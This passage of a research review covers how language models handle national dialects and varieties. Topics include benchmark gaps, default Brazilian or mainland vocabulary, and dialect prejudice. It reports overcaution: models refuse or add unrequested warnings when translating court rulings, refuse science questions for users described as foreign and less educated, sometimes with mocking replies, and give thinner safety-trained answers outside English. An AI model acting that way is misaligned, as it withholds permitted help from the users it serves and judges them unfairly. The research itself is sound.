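For African American English, Multi-VALUE seems more likely to underestimate the loss of accuracy. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models lost more accuracy on text written by people than on Multi-VALUE's output. Yang's measurements fit this. Multi-VALUE's sentences scored above 0.98 for similarity in meaning to the standard originals, where 1 is identical, while the tweets in African American English scored 0.92 against their standard versions. The two scores come from different texts, but Multi-VALUE's output does seem to stay unusually close to the standard.

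### Knowing the local words

The questions in all these tests come from American benchmarks and contain hardly any regional vocabulary, so a model could do well on them without knowing what Chileans call a drinking straw. Other researchers have tested knowledge of such words directly.

Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, used a database in which local linguists marked each country's usual words for 934 things. Each prompt told the model it came from a particular country. In one format, the model had to say whether it would use a given word for a given thing. In the other, it had to pick all the words it would use from a list.

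GPT-4o did best of the ten models on the yes-or-no questions, getting 70% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely said yes and accepted only 1.5% of the words that people do use, probably more because of how it answers such questions than because of its vocabulary. Its score on the lists was in the middle of the models' range.

For the lists, Kawasaki measured the overlap between the model's choices and the right ones, with a correction for chance:

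overlap J = words in both sets ÷ words in either set

adjusted score = (J − expected J) ÷ (1 − expected J)

The adjusted score is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for one no better than chance. The database has six words for a car, of which Argentina uses three: *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. A model that picks *auto* and *carro* has one word right, and the two sets contain four different words, so J is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Picking two of the six words at random also gives an expected J of about 0.25, so the adjusted score is 0. Picking *auto* and *coche* would give a J of 0.67 and an adjusted score of 0.56.

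The best model, again GPT-4o, averaged only 0.346. Spain had the highest average across all ten models at 0.380, followed by Argentina at 0.329. Chile had the lowest score with every model, ranging from 0.125 to 0.152.

Chile's result is hard to reconcile with an earlier and much smaller test. In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to answer 30 questions about grammar and vocabulary as speakers of seven varieties of Spanish. All nine did best as Spaniards. GPT-4o got 29 questions right as a Spaniard, 24 as a Chilean (including nine of the ten on vocabulary), and only 21 as a Mexican or Central American. Perhaps the smaller test used well-known Chilean words, such as *weón* for a friend. The Chilean entries in Kawasaki's database may also be unusual, and Kawasaki acknowledges that quirks in the labels may contribute to the differences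 between countries.

French has a similar divide. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, collected 4,633 expressions from Québec and 4,938 from France. One from Québec is *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", which means to brace yourself. Models had to choose the right definition from ten options, and GPT-4o mini had written the nine wrong ones. Of 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the expressions from France and ten on those from Québec, though most of those ten had very low scores on both. The other 28 showed no significant difference.

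Even a model trained specially for French did poorly on expressions from Québec. Chocolatine 2, whose makers fine-tuned it on English text machine-translated into French, got 72.1% on the expressions from France and 11.3% on those from Québec, where guessing gives 10%.

However, part of the gap could be because the Québec list contains more obscure expressions. The main source for France was a book of the French public's 1,001 favourite expressions, while the main sources for Québec were dictionaries, which usually include phrases that few people still use. Beauchemin and colleagues have not yet tested people, so nobody knows how a Montrealer would score on the Québec list.

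Oh and colleagues tested whether 17 models could identify which of nine national varieties of English a conversation was written in. Language models had written the conversations using the linguists' corrected rules. The best models got around 70% right. No model averaged as much as 40% on Canadian English, which mixes British spellings such as *colour* with American ones such as *organize*. Claude Opus 4.1 labelled 33% of the Canadian conversations correctly and 31% as American. Qwen3 235B labelled 69% of them as American.

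Oh and colleagues argue that misidentifying a user's language variety leads to other mistakes. For example, if a British user asks a shopping agent for red pants, the agent should buy underwear. Their argument seems right for words whose meaning differs between varieties, but a model that mistakes a Canadian for an American can still explain photosynthesis correctly. The study did not measure how often misidentifying the variety leads to a wrong answer.

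### Data, closeness and wealth

Most of this research takes its explanations from *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023), which studied machine translation and speech recognition in 13 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese and Swahili. According to Beauchemin and colleagues' summary, systems generally did better on varieties with more training data, vocabulary closer to the prestige variety, and wealthier speakers. Kantharuban and colleagues measured closeness with a rank correlation, a standard way to compare the vocabulary of two collections of text. The gap in performance varied a lot between dialects.

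The three explanations overlap. Rich countries put more text online, and a country with many publishers and universities is more likely to set the standard that others consider prestigious. A correlation between wealth and accuracy could therefore appear even if wealth had no effect of its own. Singapore is an exception to this correlation, since it is one of the richest countries per head but Singaporean English had the largest losses in Pan and colleagues' table.

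More data from a country doesn't always make models more accurate on its vocabulary. Chile has the fourth-largest share of the web text Kawasaki used to estimate how much each country writes online, but the models did worst on Chilean words when they chose from lists. Equatorial Guinea has the least text, but the models did third best on its words in the same task, apparently because its vocabulary is close to Spain's. A model that always chose the word used in Spain would do fairly well on Equatorial Guinea's vocabulary without any information about the country.

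Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was lowest for Equatorial Guinea. Kawasaki found that the amount of text from a country was generally the better predictor of accuracy on these questions, while the difference between the country's vocabulary and Spain's was the better predictor for the lists. To judge a single word, a model may need to have been trained on texts from that country that contain it, whereas a list lets the model use the words it has learned best. With only 21 countries and no access to the real training data, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

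A large collection of text from a country may also contain little of its distinctive vocabulary. Much of what Chileans publish online is in fairly standard Spanish, and they use words like *weón* mainly in conversation.

### Frontier models

Newer models still show a gap in reading African American English. Yang found it in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5. But gaps between closely related varieties now seem small when the question needs no local knowledge. Park and colleagues, for example, found a slight drop on science questions in Northern Korean. Ryan and colleagues measured a 17-point gap after alignment, but in much older models.

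Models still have more trouble with local words. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, one of the newer models in Kawasaki's test, scored 0.334 on the Spanish lists, slightly below the two-year-old GPT-4o. Leading models from late 2025 did far better on Beauchemin and colleagues' idioms, where they only had to recognise a definition, but all of them did worse on the Québec idioms than on the others.

| Model | Expressions from France | Expressions from Québec | Gap |
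|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.0% | 95.4% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.3% | 90.1% | 8.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 80.7% | 18.4 points |

The gap has narrowed across OpenAI's models, from 12.4 points in GPT-4o to 9.7 in GPT-5 and 8.2 in GPT-5.1. It may well be smaller still in newer models, but better accuracy on the standard variety does not guarantee this, since Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of the three on expressions from France and by far the worst on those from Québec.

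## Answers that come back in the wrong variety

Without instructions, a model answers in its default variety, even when it understands the question and gets the facts right. The only way to find that default is to let the model write and look at the result. Multiple-choice tests can't reveal it, because the model only replies with a letter. Questions about the varieties can't reveal it either. Vieira and colleagues put 100 such questions to a range of models, asking them, for example, to recast a Brazilian sentence in European Portuguese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.5 out of 100, and AMALIA, a small model that a Lisbon team built for European Portuguese, scored 48.3. Yet AMALIA nearly always writes European Portuguese without being told to, while Gemini 3 Flash, a later Google model, is much less consistent.

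For English, Nayeem and Rafiei had ten models answer general-knowledge questions in about 50 words, after removing any question that contained a word from their list of American and British forms. A program then checked how often short strings of words from each answer appear in American and British books, and classed between 66% and 79% of the answers as American. When the prompt asked for British English, this share fell to between 30% and 51% for the seven larger models but stayed above 63% for the three smallest, including StableLM 2, the British model.

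The program has to class every answer as British or American, and a 50-word answer about photosynthesis may contain nothing distinctively British. Some of the "American" answers to the British prompt may therefore be good British English. To find out how many, someone would have to run the program on British people's answers to the same questions.

### Brazilian by default

Portuguese is easier to score, because its European and Brazilian varieties differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. "I am working" is usually *estou a trabalhar* in Portugal and *estou trabalhando* in Brazil, so a scorer can usually identify the variety from even a short answer.

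Ferreira and colleagues built their test, P3B3, from 74 dialogues on everyday subjects such as transport and shopping. The dialogues have two to six user messages each, 203 in all. Two language experts worded the messages to fit either variety but chose subjects where the answers would differ. In one dialogue, the user's car is at the garage and they ask how else to get around. Most answers will mention the bus, and the word for "bus" shows which variety the answer is in.

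Each of 20 models responded to the dialogues three times: once with no mention of variety, once instructed to write Brazilian Portuguese, and once instructed to write European Portuguese. Gemini 3 Flash then judged every reply. On the scale below, 0 is fully Brazilian and 100 is fully European, and neither end is better.

| Model | No instruction | Told to write Brazilian | Told to write European |
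|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 (specialised in Brazilian Portuguese) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio 8B | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 22.5 | 9.6 | 88.5 |
| Gervásio 70B | 22.8 | 10.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
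| AMALIA 9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

Without an instruction, 18 of the 20 models scored below 50, but 11 scored above 85 when told to write European Portuguese. Most of them, even Sabiá-4, can therefore write it but don't unless asked. AMALIA, by contrast, was the model least able to write Brazilian Portuguese on request.

Some of the larger, newer models scored near the middle, which Ferreira and colleagues describe as more balanced. An average of 50 could mean that half the replies are European and half Brazilian, or that every reply is a mixture. Linguists who read a sample of replies to the European instruction found that weaker models often mixed Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. In a letter to a landlord in Lisbon, such a mixture may be worse than consistent Brazilian Portuguese, because it is wrong in both countries.

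The instruction came only in the first message, and its effect could wear off. Most models that began with strongly European Portuguese kept using it over the first three replies, though Llama was an exception. Models whose first replies were less European drifted back towards Brazilian forms, probably because a model continues from the whole conversation, which by the third reply includes its own earlier Brazilian wording. Only eight of the dialogues have more than three user messages, so the test can't show what happens in a long session of drafting and redrafting.

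These dialogues are meant to be neutral, but real users write in their own variety, and ideally the model would follow them. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that many models don't. Its test has 70 European Portuguese sentences, each with a gap to be filled by either a European or a Brazilian word. In a sentence about going to the station to buy a ticket, for example, the choice is between the European *comboios* and the Brazilian *trem*. Only AMALIA and EuroLLM 9B, the model on which AMALIA is based, chose the European word more than half the time. Gemma 3 12B chose it for 21% of the sentences, although it scored 92.9 on P3B3 when told to write European Portuguese.

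### AMALIA and Gervásio

Gervásio was built from Llama by fine-tuning alone. The smaller version scored practically the same as Llama 3.1 8B by default and slightly worse when told to write European Portuguese. The larger version scored about seven points above Llama 3.3 70B in both settings.

AMALIA's developers intervened earlier, reworking the last phase of EuroLLM's pretraining before they fine-tuned the model. They added 5.8 billion tokens from Portugal's web archive, about 5% of the text in that phase. Ferreira and colleagues conclude from the contrast with Gervásio that pretraining and scale play a critical role.

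That may be right, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. EuroLLM was a much better starting point than Llama. In an earlier version of P3B3, Simplício and colleagues told models to write European Portuguese, and EuroLLM 9B scored 70.5 against 27.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. AMALIA's fine-tuning data also included more than 500 million tokens of Portuguese, much of it generated or translated for the purpose. The starting point probably doesn't explain everything, since the larger EuroLLM still writes mostly Brazilian Portuguese by default. To separate the effect of the archive text from that of the fine-tuning, someone would have to give EuroLLM the same fine-tuning without the archive text.

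### How far to trust the Portuguese scores

Gemini 3 Flash graded its own replies and gave itself almost full marks for European Portuguese. This self-grading seems to have distorted the results only slightly. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, which gave Gemini 98.7 instead of 99.8 with the European instruction and 61.2 instead of 63.7 without one. Two simpler classifiers also ranked Gemini's replies without an instruction as the most European after AMALIA's. On a sample of 200 replies, Gemini's scores differed from those of human experts by an average of 1.58 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts differed from each other by 2.07.

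P3B3 comes from a group that also helped build AMALIA, which is a more obvious conflict of interest, but AMALIA's lead is too large for a slightly generous judge to explain. Scores in the middle of the scale are less dependable. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8 in the earlier version of the test, which used a different judge, and 47.7 in the later one, while AMALIA scored 95.9 in both.

The prompts may not be neutral either. One, about reaching a city centre, uses the phrase *de carro ou de transportes*, "by car or by public transport", which sounds European. A Brazilian would more likely write *de transporte público*. If such hints have any effect, they should make the replies more European, so the Brazilian default would be even stronger with neutral prompts. Running the two classifiers on the prompts would be an easy way to check for such hints.

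### Mainland words in Traditional characters

Lyu and colleagues counted misaligned answers in Chinese using SC-TC-Bench, which covers 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan. They gave 11 models a definition of each thing in Simplified or Traditional characters, asked for the word, and repeated every question 15 times. If a model answered a Simplified question with the Taiwanese word, or the reverse, they counted the answer as misaligned, even if the model wrote it in the same characters as the question.

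Ten of the 11 models gave more correct answers in Simplified Chinese. The exception was Breeze, a model made for Traditional Chinese, which did about equally well in both. Taiwan-LLM, also made for Traditional Chinese, did better in Simplified. All 11 gave more misaligned answers to Traditional prompts. On average, a model answered Traditional prompts with the mainland word at least three times out of 15 for 37.5 of the 110 items, and answered Simplified prompts with the Taiwanese word that often for only 4.4.

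In the term-by-term results, GPT-4o answered Traditional Chinese prompts with the Taiwanese word about 22% of the time and the mainland word about 44% of the time. The rest of its answers were other words, some wrong and some just unusual. GPT-4o sometimes did worse than its predecessors. Asked for the word for a digital camera, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the Taiwanese 數位相機 (*shuwei xiangji*) all 15 times, while GPT-4o gave the mainland word all 15 times.

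Lyu and colleagues think the training data are the main cause. They had no access to the models' actual training data, so they counted how often the words appeared in nine public collections of Chinese text. In one from Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, the items that models often got wrong appeared more often under their mainland names than their Taiwanese ones, by 58 to 43 on average. For the other items, the Taiwanese names were more common, by 21 to 3.

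But people in Taiwan may also use some of these "mainland" words. For "bicycle", the test accepts only 腳踏車 (*jiaotache*) and counts 自行車 (*zixingche*) as misaligned, though 自行車 is also common in Taiwan. Three Taiwanese reviewers checked whether the Taiwanese words were in frequent use, but this doesn't rule out that the mainland words are too. The real error rate is therefore probably lower than the reported one, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 37.5 to 4.4.

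The experiments ended in May 2025, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were among the newest models tested. Today's models may do better, as the newer ones did in Portuguese.

### Taiwanese names in a hiring task

The second part of SC-TC-Bench gave a very different result. Lyu and colleagues gave the same models lists of 20 employees' names, ten common in mainland China and ten common in Taiwan. In English, Simplified Chinese or Traditional Chinese, they told the models that all the employees were equally able and asked them to pick one based on how qualified the name made the person seem. Most models picked someone when they should have declined, and most chose Taiwanese names more than half the time in all three prompt languages. ChatGLM-2, a mainland model, favoured mainland names in all three languages, and Taiwan-LLM did so in English and Simplified Chinese.

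Lyu and colleagues tested, one at a time, possible explanations for the preference for Taiwanese names. Choosing equally popular names from each side made little difference. Gender explained a little of the preference, because most models favored men's names and only 18 of the 152 mainland names were men's, compared with half of the 200 Taiwanese names. With equal numbers of men and women from each side, the preference shrank but remained in most models.

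The characters in the names seem to matter more. Two models' output included unrequested reasons for their choices, and these used words like "talented" and "wisdom" more often for the Taiwanese names. Many of the Taiwanese names, but none of the mainland ones, contain 俊 (*jun*, "handsome" or "talented") or 宇 (*yu*, "universe"). In a separate experiment with pairs of names that differed only in the surname, models tended to choose the surname they also gave a higher probability when completing a name.

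Lyu and colleagues then used three names that exist in both places and listed each in both scripts, so only the script differed. Most models now preferred the Simplified version. They suggest that tokenisation contributes, because most of the tokenisers split Traditional names into more pieces than Simplified ones.

Their own results make that doubtful. Breeze's tokeniser splits Simplified names into more pieces, yet Breeze preferred the Simplified versions, as GPT-4o did. Qwen-1.5, whose tokeniser splits Traditional names into more pieces, was the only model that consistently preferred the Traditional versions. So splitting a name into more pieces doesn't reliably make a model more or less likely to prefer it.

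Age might also explain some of the original preference, but Lyu and colleagues did not test for this. The mainland list includes names such as Jianguo ("build the nation"), which was popular around the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, while many of the Taiwanese names sound a generation or two younger. A model choosing an employee might prefer the younger-sounding name.

GPT-4o wrote mainland words for everyday objects, chose Taiwanese names from the mixed lists, and switched to the mainland version when the names were the same. The two tasks measure different things, so their results neither add up to a "pro-mainland bias" nor cancel out. The first measures which word the model is most likely to produce. The second measures which of 20 names it picks from a list, where gender, pleasant meanings and perhaps age also influence the choice. Neither measures how the model treats Taiwan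 as a political subject, which needs separate tests.

### What the wrong variety costs

An answer in the wrong variety is usually a small problem for someone who only wants to read it. When Vieira and colleagues prepared model answers for their test of European Portuguese, the Portuguese linguists writing the test gave five points out of five to an explanation of "crocodile tears" in European Portuguese. Even they took off only one point when the example sentence in the same explanation used Brazilian forms, including *carteira de motorista* for a driving licence.

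The wrong variety causes more trouble when users have to put their name to the text. A teacher in Porto may mark *carteira de motorista* as a mistake, and a contract that switches between two countries' terms can lead to disputes about what they mean. One item in SC-TC-Bench is a fine. The term in Taiwanese law for a fine from a government agency is 罰鍰 (*fahuan*), and none of the 11 models produced it in any of their 165 answers to the Traditional prompt. Most gave 罰款 (*fakuan*), which people in Taiwan also use in conversation but would be the wrong term in a formal notice of an administrative penalty.

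Nayeem and Rafiei also worry about homogenisation, the gradual loss of local forms. This could happen if people publish what chatbots write and developers then train new models on it, so that the default variety takes up a larger share of the training text each time. None of these experiments measures this effect. Measuring it would require comparing what people in, say, Portugal or Taiwan wrote before and after they began using chatbots.

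Many speakers may not mind the default variety, or may even prefer a common standard. A company that sells software in every Portuguese-speaking country might want a single version of its manual, and a Nigerian applying to an American university might want American spelling. None of these studies asked ordinary users what they wanted, so the scores don't measure how many people the default bothers. Preferences probably vary by task as well as by person, since someone who happily follows a Brazilian recipe may still object to Brazilian spelling in their child's homework.

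People who mind getting answers in the wrong variety can ask for their own, and the better models will mostly use it. An immigrant learning Portuguese in Lisbon benefits less from this option, because they may not know that *trem* is Brazilian and so have no reason to ask.

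## Refusals and guarded treatment that depend on how the user writes

Users can at least read an answer in the wrong variety, but a refusal gives them no answer, and those who get a vague reply may not realise that a fuller one was possible. A common side effect of safety training is over-refusal, in which the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Whether it does so can depend on the language of the request and on what the model infers about the user. Most of the evidence on refusals compares whole languages, and most of the evidence on dialect concerns how models judge people, so neither fully shows whether refusals and vague replies depend on which national variety the user writes.

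### How a model learns where to refuse

In safety training, a model learns from harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. Good training data also include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process (stop a program). The model becomes more likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples, without being given a rule.

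Inside the model, each request becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Much simplified, the model then behaves as if it applied this test:

refuse if h · r > t

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the request, r is the direction that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and t is a threshold. The product h · r measures how far the request lies along r, toward the harmful examples.

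Both the wording and the meaning of a request affect h. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 5 and a harmless question about medicines scores 4.6 in American English, so the model answers it. The same question in another variety might score 5.2 and be refused. A question about photosynthesis that scores 1 would be answered in both. If nearly all the safety examples were in English, training could have corrected many such mistakes in English but few in Korean or Swahili.

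Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, plotted several models' internal representations of requests, reduced from thousands of dimensions to two. Requests that models often refuse wrongly tended to lie near the border between harmless and harmful requests, and the arrangement differed between languages. A two-dimensional plot can make points look closer together than they are, so the plots are better treated as an illustration than as proof.

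Mistakes happen in the other direction too: models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with less training data, as Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Bridges Safety?*

### What safety training costs in other languages

Counting refusals misses the answers that safety training has made worse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to capture both by comparing four models with copies of themselves from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. They put the same 300 harmless but dangerous-looking requests to each pair in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5 mini then judged which of the two answers was more helpful. They define the safety cost in a language L as

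cost(L) = P(the unaligned copy's answer is more helpful than the aligned model's, in L)

and compare languages by subtracting the cost in English. The table gives the average difference for the five other languages, in percentage points. The middle column covers only pairs of answers of similar length, because a judge may simply like longer answers. The last column comes from a separate set of ordinary requests that nobody would mistake for harmful ones.

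| Model | Dangerous-looking requests | Same, answers of similar length | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | not given |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | not given |

The abstract's claim that users of other languages "consistently" fare worse than English users holds for two of the four models. With Llama there is almost no difference, and with Qwen3 English users fare worst.

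The word "cost" is also a little misleading, because a figure of 50% would mean that the two versions were equally helpful. Gemma's figure was 17.5% in English and about 37% in the other languages, so the judge preferred the safety-trained Gemma everywhere, though by much less outside English. Part of its lead over the altered copy probably comes from damage to the copy, which did somewhat worse than the original on general tests and wrote unusually short answers in English. But damage alone should have produced a similar gap on ordinary requests, where the gap mostly disappeared.

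Of the 100 hardest requests, Gemma refused 22 in English and between 33 and 53 in each of the five other languages. Its altered copy refused none in any of these languages.

On the two easier sets of requests, refusals explain much less of the helpfulness lost through safety training. The models refused only slightly more often outside English, yet that loss still grew for Gemma and Qwen2.5. Yoon and colleagues had another model sort the judge's reasons in cases where both versions answered. The most common reasons were that the better answer was more practical or more thorough. When asked for a way to test security cameras, for example, the safety-trained Qwen2.5 listed ten checks and its copy listed 14, including whether the camera responds when an alarm goes off.

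One pair of lists proves little, since the length of a model's lists can vary from day to day. But the general pattern makes sense, because safety training makes all kinds of cautious answers more likely, and a refusal is only the most extreme kind. A request that almost triggers a refusal may therefore get an answer that leaves out the useful details.

Yoon and colleagues also trained two models themselves to avoid relying on altered copies. Both started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One then got 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other got 20,000 safety examples, all in English. The penalty from safety training was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% across Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

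In this case, the English safety data mainly made English answers worse, most likely because the caution the model learned in English only partly carried over to the other languages. Which users get worse answers depends on how the model is trained, so one can't infer it from the fact that most safety data are in English.

### Swahili prompts and Swiss court rulings

In an extreme case, GPT-5.2 showed caution in only one language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested it on the same 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and Swahili. It refused to complete 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

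Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this appears to be that group's share of all refusals, since 30 out of 169 is 17.8%. Each group had 50 sentences, so a refusal rate should be a multiple of 2%. GPT-5.2 probably refused 30 of the 50 sentences about a Black person.

Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the templates are neutral, which is debatable for a template like "A [group] tends to...", since almost any completion would be a generalisation. In the race and ethnicity category, their judge found stereotypes in 39.2% of the English completions and 51.2% of the Swahili ones. Some of that difference may be due to refusals, which contain no stereotypes, so Swahili speakers may have seen more stereotypes because they got fewer refusals. The Swahili sentences were also machine translations with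 mistakes, including a wrong word for "Sikh", so GPT-5.2 may have failed to recognise some of the groups.

The language of the answer can matter as well as the language of the question. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) took 100 passages containing such descriptions, prepared each in German, French, Italian and English, and asked five openly released models to translate and summarise them.

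| Translating into | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B refuses | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B refuses | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B adds a warning | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |
| Apertus 70B adds a warning | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |

Llama was about seven times as likely to refuse to translate into French as into German. Gemma and Apertus almost never refused, but they added warnings about the content, most often in English. These warnings are a nuisance in a court document, where the translation is supposed to contain only what the original contains. The fifth model, Qwen3 32B, neither refused nor added warnings.

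Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the clerk's instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the translation. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. This is the firmest result in the study, because the passage and the task stay the same and only the instruction changes. But Wuhrmann and colleagues made every request three times and attributed about 27% of the variation to randomness, so a clerk who gets a refusal might do well to try again.

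All of these experiments compare different languages, not varieties of one language, so their percentages don't apply to varieties. Yoon and colleagues explicitly leave dialects for later work. The Portuguese of Lisbon and São Paulo share most of their words, unlike English and Swahili, so a model should represent a request in almost the same way in either variety. Only requests already close to the refusal threshold should get different treatment.

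The finding that refusal depends on form as well as content does carry over to national varieties, so a developer who has tested refusals in one variety can't assume the model will refuse the same requests in the other. The closest thing to a direct test is the work on political questions in the two Chinese scripts, which the next section covers.

### Users described as foreign or uneducated

Even within a single language, a model can respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. The questions were always in standard English. In one biography, Alexei writes, "I come from small village in Russia, not much school there". Others describe a neuroscientist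 from Boston and a Texan who didn't get "much schoolin'".

They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all of which are now museum pieces. Only Claude's refusals changed much.

| Claude 3 Opus, by user | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% |

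Neither being foreign nor having little education made a real difference by itself, but the two together tripled the refusals. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in a second experiment, which used biographies that differed only in country and education. Claude got 95.6% of the science questions right with no biography, 94.8% for an educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. Refusals counted as incorrect answers, so the two results overlap.

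Some of the refusals were on subjects covered in school biology. When a villager asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told him to ask a doctor and offered to talk about his interests instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for educated users and for the other two models.

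The printed examples suggest that part of this was confusion. Asked about the amniotic egg, Claude replied that "my schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things" and that it knew more about fixing cars. Here Claude is speaking as the man in the biography instead of answering him. The prompt contained a first-person introduction followed by a question, without explaining how they were related, so a model could easily take the introduction as a role to play. In other replies, Claude addresses the user and says that the question lies outside his experience, so role-play can't account for everything.

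The biographies are also caricatures, mostly written by a language model, and they state the user's background. Real people seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have as much information about them. The experiment is good evidence that a description of the user could change whether a 2024 model answered, but weaker evidence about people who simply write in their own variety.

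### Judgements of people who write in dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would infer such a description from the writing alone. They adapted a method that linguists use on human listeners. They put tweets in African American English, or versions of the same tweets in standard American English, into prompts that did not mention race, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be". Then they compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

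The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked the African American English tweets with words like "lazy", "dirty" and "aggressive". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

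The most useful comparison is between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since only GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the models' adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect hinted at the speaker's race, the average did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). Raters can easily spot an insult aimed at a named group and mark it down, but they would have little chance to do so for an association that never appears in an answer.

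Those models are history too, but two later studies found much the same thing. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 of the same pairs of tweets with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers expressed the differences as

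d = average difference in rating ÷ standard deviation of the differences

where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For how articulate a tweet was, d lay between 0.59 and 0.69 in favour of standard English. For determination it was below 0.2. When DeepSeek saw both versions of a tweet together, its effects grew by about half on average. Further versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

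Some of the difference in the "articulate" ratings may reflect how well the texts were written, since crowd workers wrote the standard versions and probably tidied up hasty tweets as they did so. This explains less well why the models also favoured standard English on traits like intelligence.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and had them translated into standard German. They showed ten models each pair of versions as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B" and asked them to decide, for example, which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. A score of 1 means the model always made the stereotypical choice, and 0 means it showed no preference.

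GPT-5 Mini, the newest of the ten, scored 0.91 on the choices about education, which means it gave the dialect writer the less educated role more than 95% of the time. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. These scores need some discounting because the task shows the model two writers side by side and has it assign each a role, so a slight bias that would hardly affect an ordinary conversation can decide nearly every choice.

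These three studies show that models draw conclusions about people from their dialect, but none of them measured refusals. The experiment with biographies suggests that such conclusions could make a model more guarded, though no study in this group tested whether a model that infers something from a user's dialect then becomes more guarded with that user.

Automatic filters can turn dialect into a reason for refusal more directly. Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that programs for detecting hate speech were more likely to flag text in African American English. A company that puts such a filter in front of its chatbot would block some messages written in African American English before they reached the model.

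### Three different causes

When a model treats two varieties differently, the cause may be unfamiliar wording, an inference about who the user is, or a word that means something else in the other variety. These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

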